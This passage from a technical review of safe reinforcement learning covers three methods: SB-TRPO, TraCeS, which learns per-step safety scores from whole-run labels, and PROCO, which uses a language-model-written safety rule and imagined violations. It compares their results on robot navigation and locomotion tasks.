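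They also describe a weakness that comes directly from the binary signal. On CarCircle2, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while, because the update does not depend on how far a safe policy is from danger. If a batch contains no violations, the estimated cost gradient is zero and SB-TRPO takes the pure reward step, which may move the policy back towards the safety boundary. Wagner and colleagues note that on the goal and push tasks, a cost appears only when the robot touches a hazard, so most updates contain little information about near misses.

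### One label for a whole run

Violations can also be frequent but not individually labeled. A supervisor who watches a robot for ten minutes may be able to say that the run was unsafe, but not which steps were unsafe. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train on such judgments. Their method, TraCeS, receives a single label for each run or part of a run, but not the cost of each step or the cost limit.

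Its safety model assigns each step a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores to get the probability that the run is safe. Each score is the probability after the step divided by the probability before it. If four steps have scores of 1, 0.98, 0.3 and 0.9, the run has a 26% probability of being safe. The logarithms of the scores add up, so they can serve as costs. In this example, the third step accounts for about 90% of the total cost. Training only adjusts the product to match the run's label, so the model learns which steps make a run unsafe from many safe and unsafe runs of different lengths.

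A score can't exceed 1, so a later step can never make an unsafe run safe. The score also depends on a running summary of the run so far, so the same contact with a hazard may be harmless early on but make the run unsafe when the robot has almost used up its allowance. The policy and the cost critic also receive this summary, which gives them the record of past cost that an ordinary critic lacks.

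TraCeS then trains with PPO-Lagrangian and requires the average sum of log scores to be at least log 0.9, or −0.105. Without discounting, this guarantees that the average predicted probability of a safe run is at least 90%. The requirement is stricter than that guarantee. If the predicted probability of safety is 100% for 95% of a policy's runs and 1% for the rest, the average is 95%, but the policy fails because its average sum of log scores is −0.23. However, Low and Kumar also discount the log scores, so the guarantee no longer holds and late violations again count for very little. With γ = 0.99, a step that reduces the probability of safety from 100% to 5% adds only −0.02 if it comes at step 500.

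Before the main training, the model learned from existing recordings until it classified about 95% of runs correctly. Low and Kumar don't report a comparable accuracy for single steps. Their plots show that the model assigns little blame to stretches without violations and the most to the five steps after the cost passes the limit of 25. It therefore identifies the point where a run becomes unsafe, though slightly late, better than it identifies the 25 violations before that point. This is reasonable, because those violations alone would not have changed the run's label.

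During the main training, TraCeS used labels for another 2,600 to 8,800 runs, depending on the task. To reduce labeling, it requested labels only for runs the model was uncertain about. RLSF, a rival method that must be given the cost limit, needed more labels on six of the eight tasks where Low and Kumar tested both. The average cost of TraCeS's finished policies was below 25 on all twelve tasks, over eight seeds with 100 test runs each. PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true costs, exceeded 25 on five tasks. Its reward was 15–27% higher than TraCeS's on three of the four MuJoCo speed tasks, but lower on Hopper.

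A program produced all the labels by counting the true costs, so the results don't show how well TraCeS works when human labelers make mistakes. TraCeS also doesn't solve the problem of missing violations. If every label is "safe", the model fits the data perfectly by giving every step a score of 1. TraCeS also trains an ordinary critic on the log scores, which the critic can underestimate as it would any other cost.

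### From a written rule to imagined violations

Xue and colleagues address the case where a robot can't experiment and its data contain no violations. Suppose a supervisor stops the robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded state in such a run is safe, but without the supervisor, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. An algorithm trained only on safe states gets no signal to avoid this one.

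The PROCO method starts from a plain-language description of the rule. For one of the pushing tasks, the rule is that being within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar is unsafe. A large language model receives this description and an explanation of the sensor readings, then writes a short program that marks each state as safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to be somewhat cautious, so that the program also marks states close to a violation as unsafe.

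PROCO checks that the program recognises all 100 unsafe examples that Xue and colleagues kept for this purpose, and that it marks between 10% and 30% of the safe data as unsafe. If the program fails either check, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

To simulate violations, PROCO trains several networks on the recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and action. Starting from recorded states, it adds some noise to the policy's actions and predicts one step ahead. If any of five networks predicts a state that the program marks as unsafe, PROCO counts the step as a violation and adds it to the critic's training data. A single step is often enough to reach an unsafe state because the cautious program has moved the boundary of the unsafe region closer to the recorded states. Predicting further ahead made the navigation policies less safe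 because the networks' errors accumulate.

The critic applies the reachability rule to these labels and learns which states lead to a violation whatever the robot does. Existing offline algorithms then use this critic to train the policy on the original recordings. Xue and colleagues tested PROCO with three such algorithms on 17 tasks, with three seeds. They reported returns relative to the range in the data and counted a scaled cost of 1 or less as safe, which appears to allow ten unsafe steps per episode.

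| Algorithm | Return / cost without PROCO | Safe tasks | Return / cost with PROCO | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 of 17 |

Cost and reward both fall sharply. On CarGoal2, FISOR's cost fell from 14.56 to 0.52 and its return from 0.80 to 0.03, so the car hardly moved towards its goals. Xue and colleagues report safety improvements of more than 400%, which seems to be the drop in cost as a percentage of the limit. With FISOR, the cost itself fell by 94%.

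Both sources of information contributed. Safety dropped sharply when PROCO used the written rule without imagined steps, and it was also poor when the language model was not asked to be cautious. But the test data were probably more informative than recordings of a careful operator would be, because Xue and colleagues made them by deleting the violations from an existing collection, which left many states right next to a violation. The policy never trained on the 100 unsafe examples, but someone would still have to obtain them.

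### When the distance is wrong

PROCO's programs also show that a measure of danger can mark too few states or too many. In the pushing task, the first program marked states within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar, which covered only 2% of the safe data. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and marked 40%. The third used 0.45 and 0.6 metres. A threshold that is too small leaves the critic with almost nothing to learn from, while one that is too large keeps the robot out of places it has to go.

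Sensor readings can be misleading. In this task, the reading doesn't reach zero when the robot touches a pillar, because the pillar has a radius of up to 0.3 metres. A program that checked for a distance of zero would never register a collision. On the Walker2d speed task, the rule limits speed, but the robot's sensors report only the speed at the end of each step. Even with a safety margin of 5%, the first program missed 2 of the 100 real violations. With a margin of 10% it missed one, and the language model then increased the margin to 15%.

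Some errors arise because distance leaves out other information that affects safety. A car 12 metres from an obstacle can easily stop if it is travelling at 5 metres per second, but at 12 metres per second it needs 14.4 metres. A simple penalty for being close treats both cases alike. A critic that predicts the smallest future distance can distinguish them if the state includes speed. Straight-line distance also indicates danger where there is none when a wall separates the robot from the hazard. If the rule covers hazards but not fragile vases, a robot may avoid the hazards by driving through the vases.

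Safe recordings can't reveal a mistake of this last kind because the correct rule and the wrong one both label them safe. PROCO found the errors in its speed program only by testing the program on real violations. When Xue and colleagues removed the rounds of correction, the average cost with FISOR rose from 0.60 to 1.45, back over the limit.
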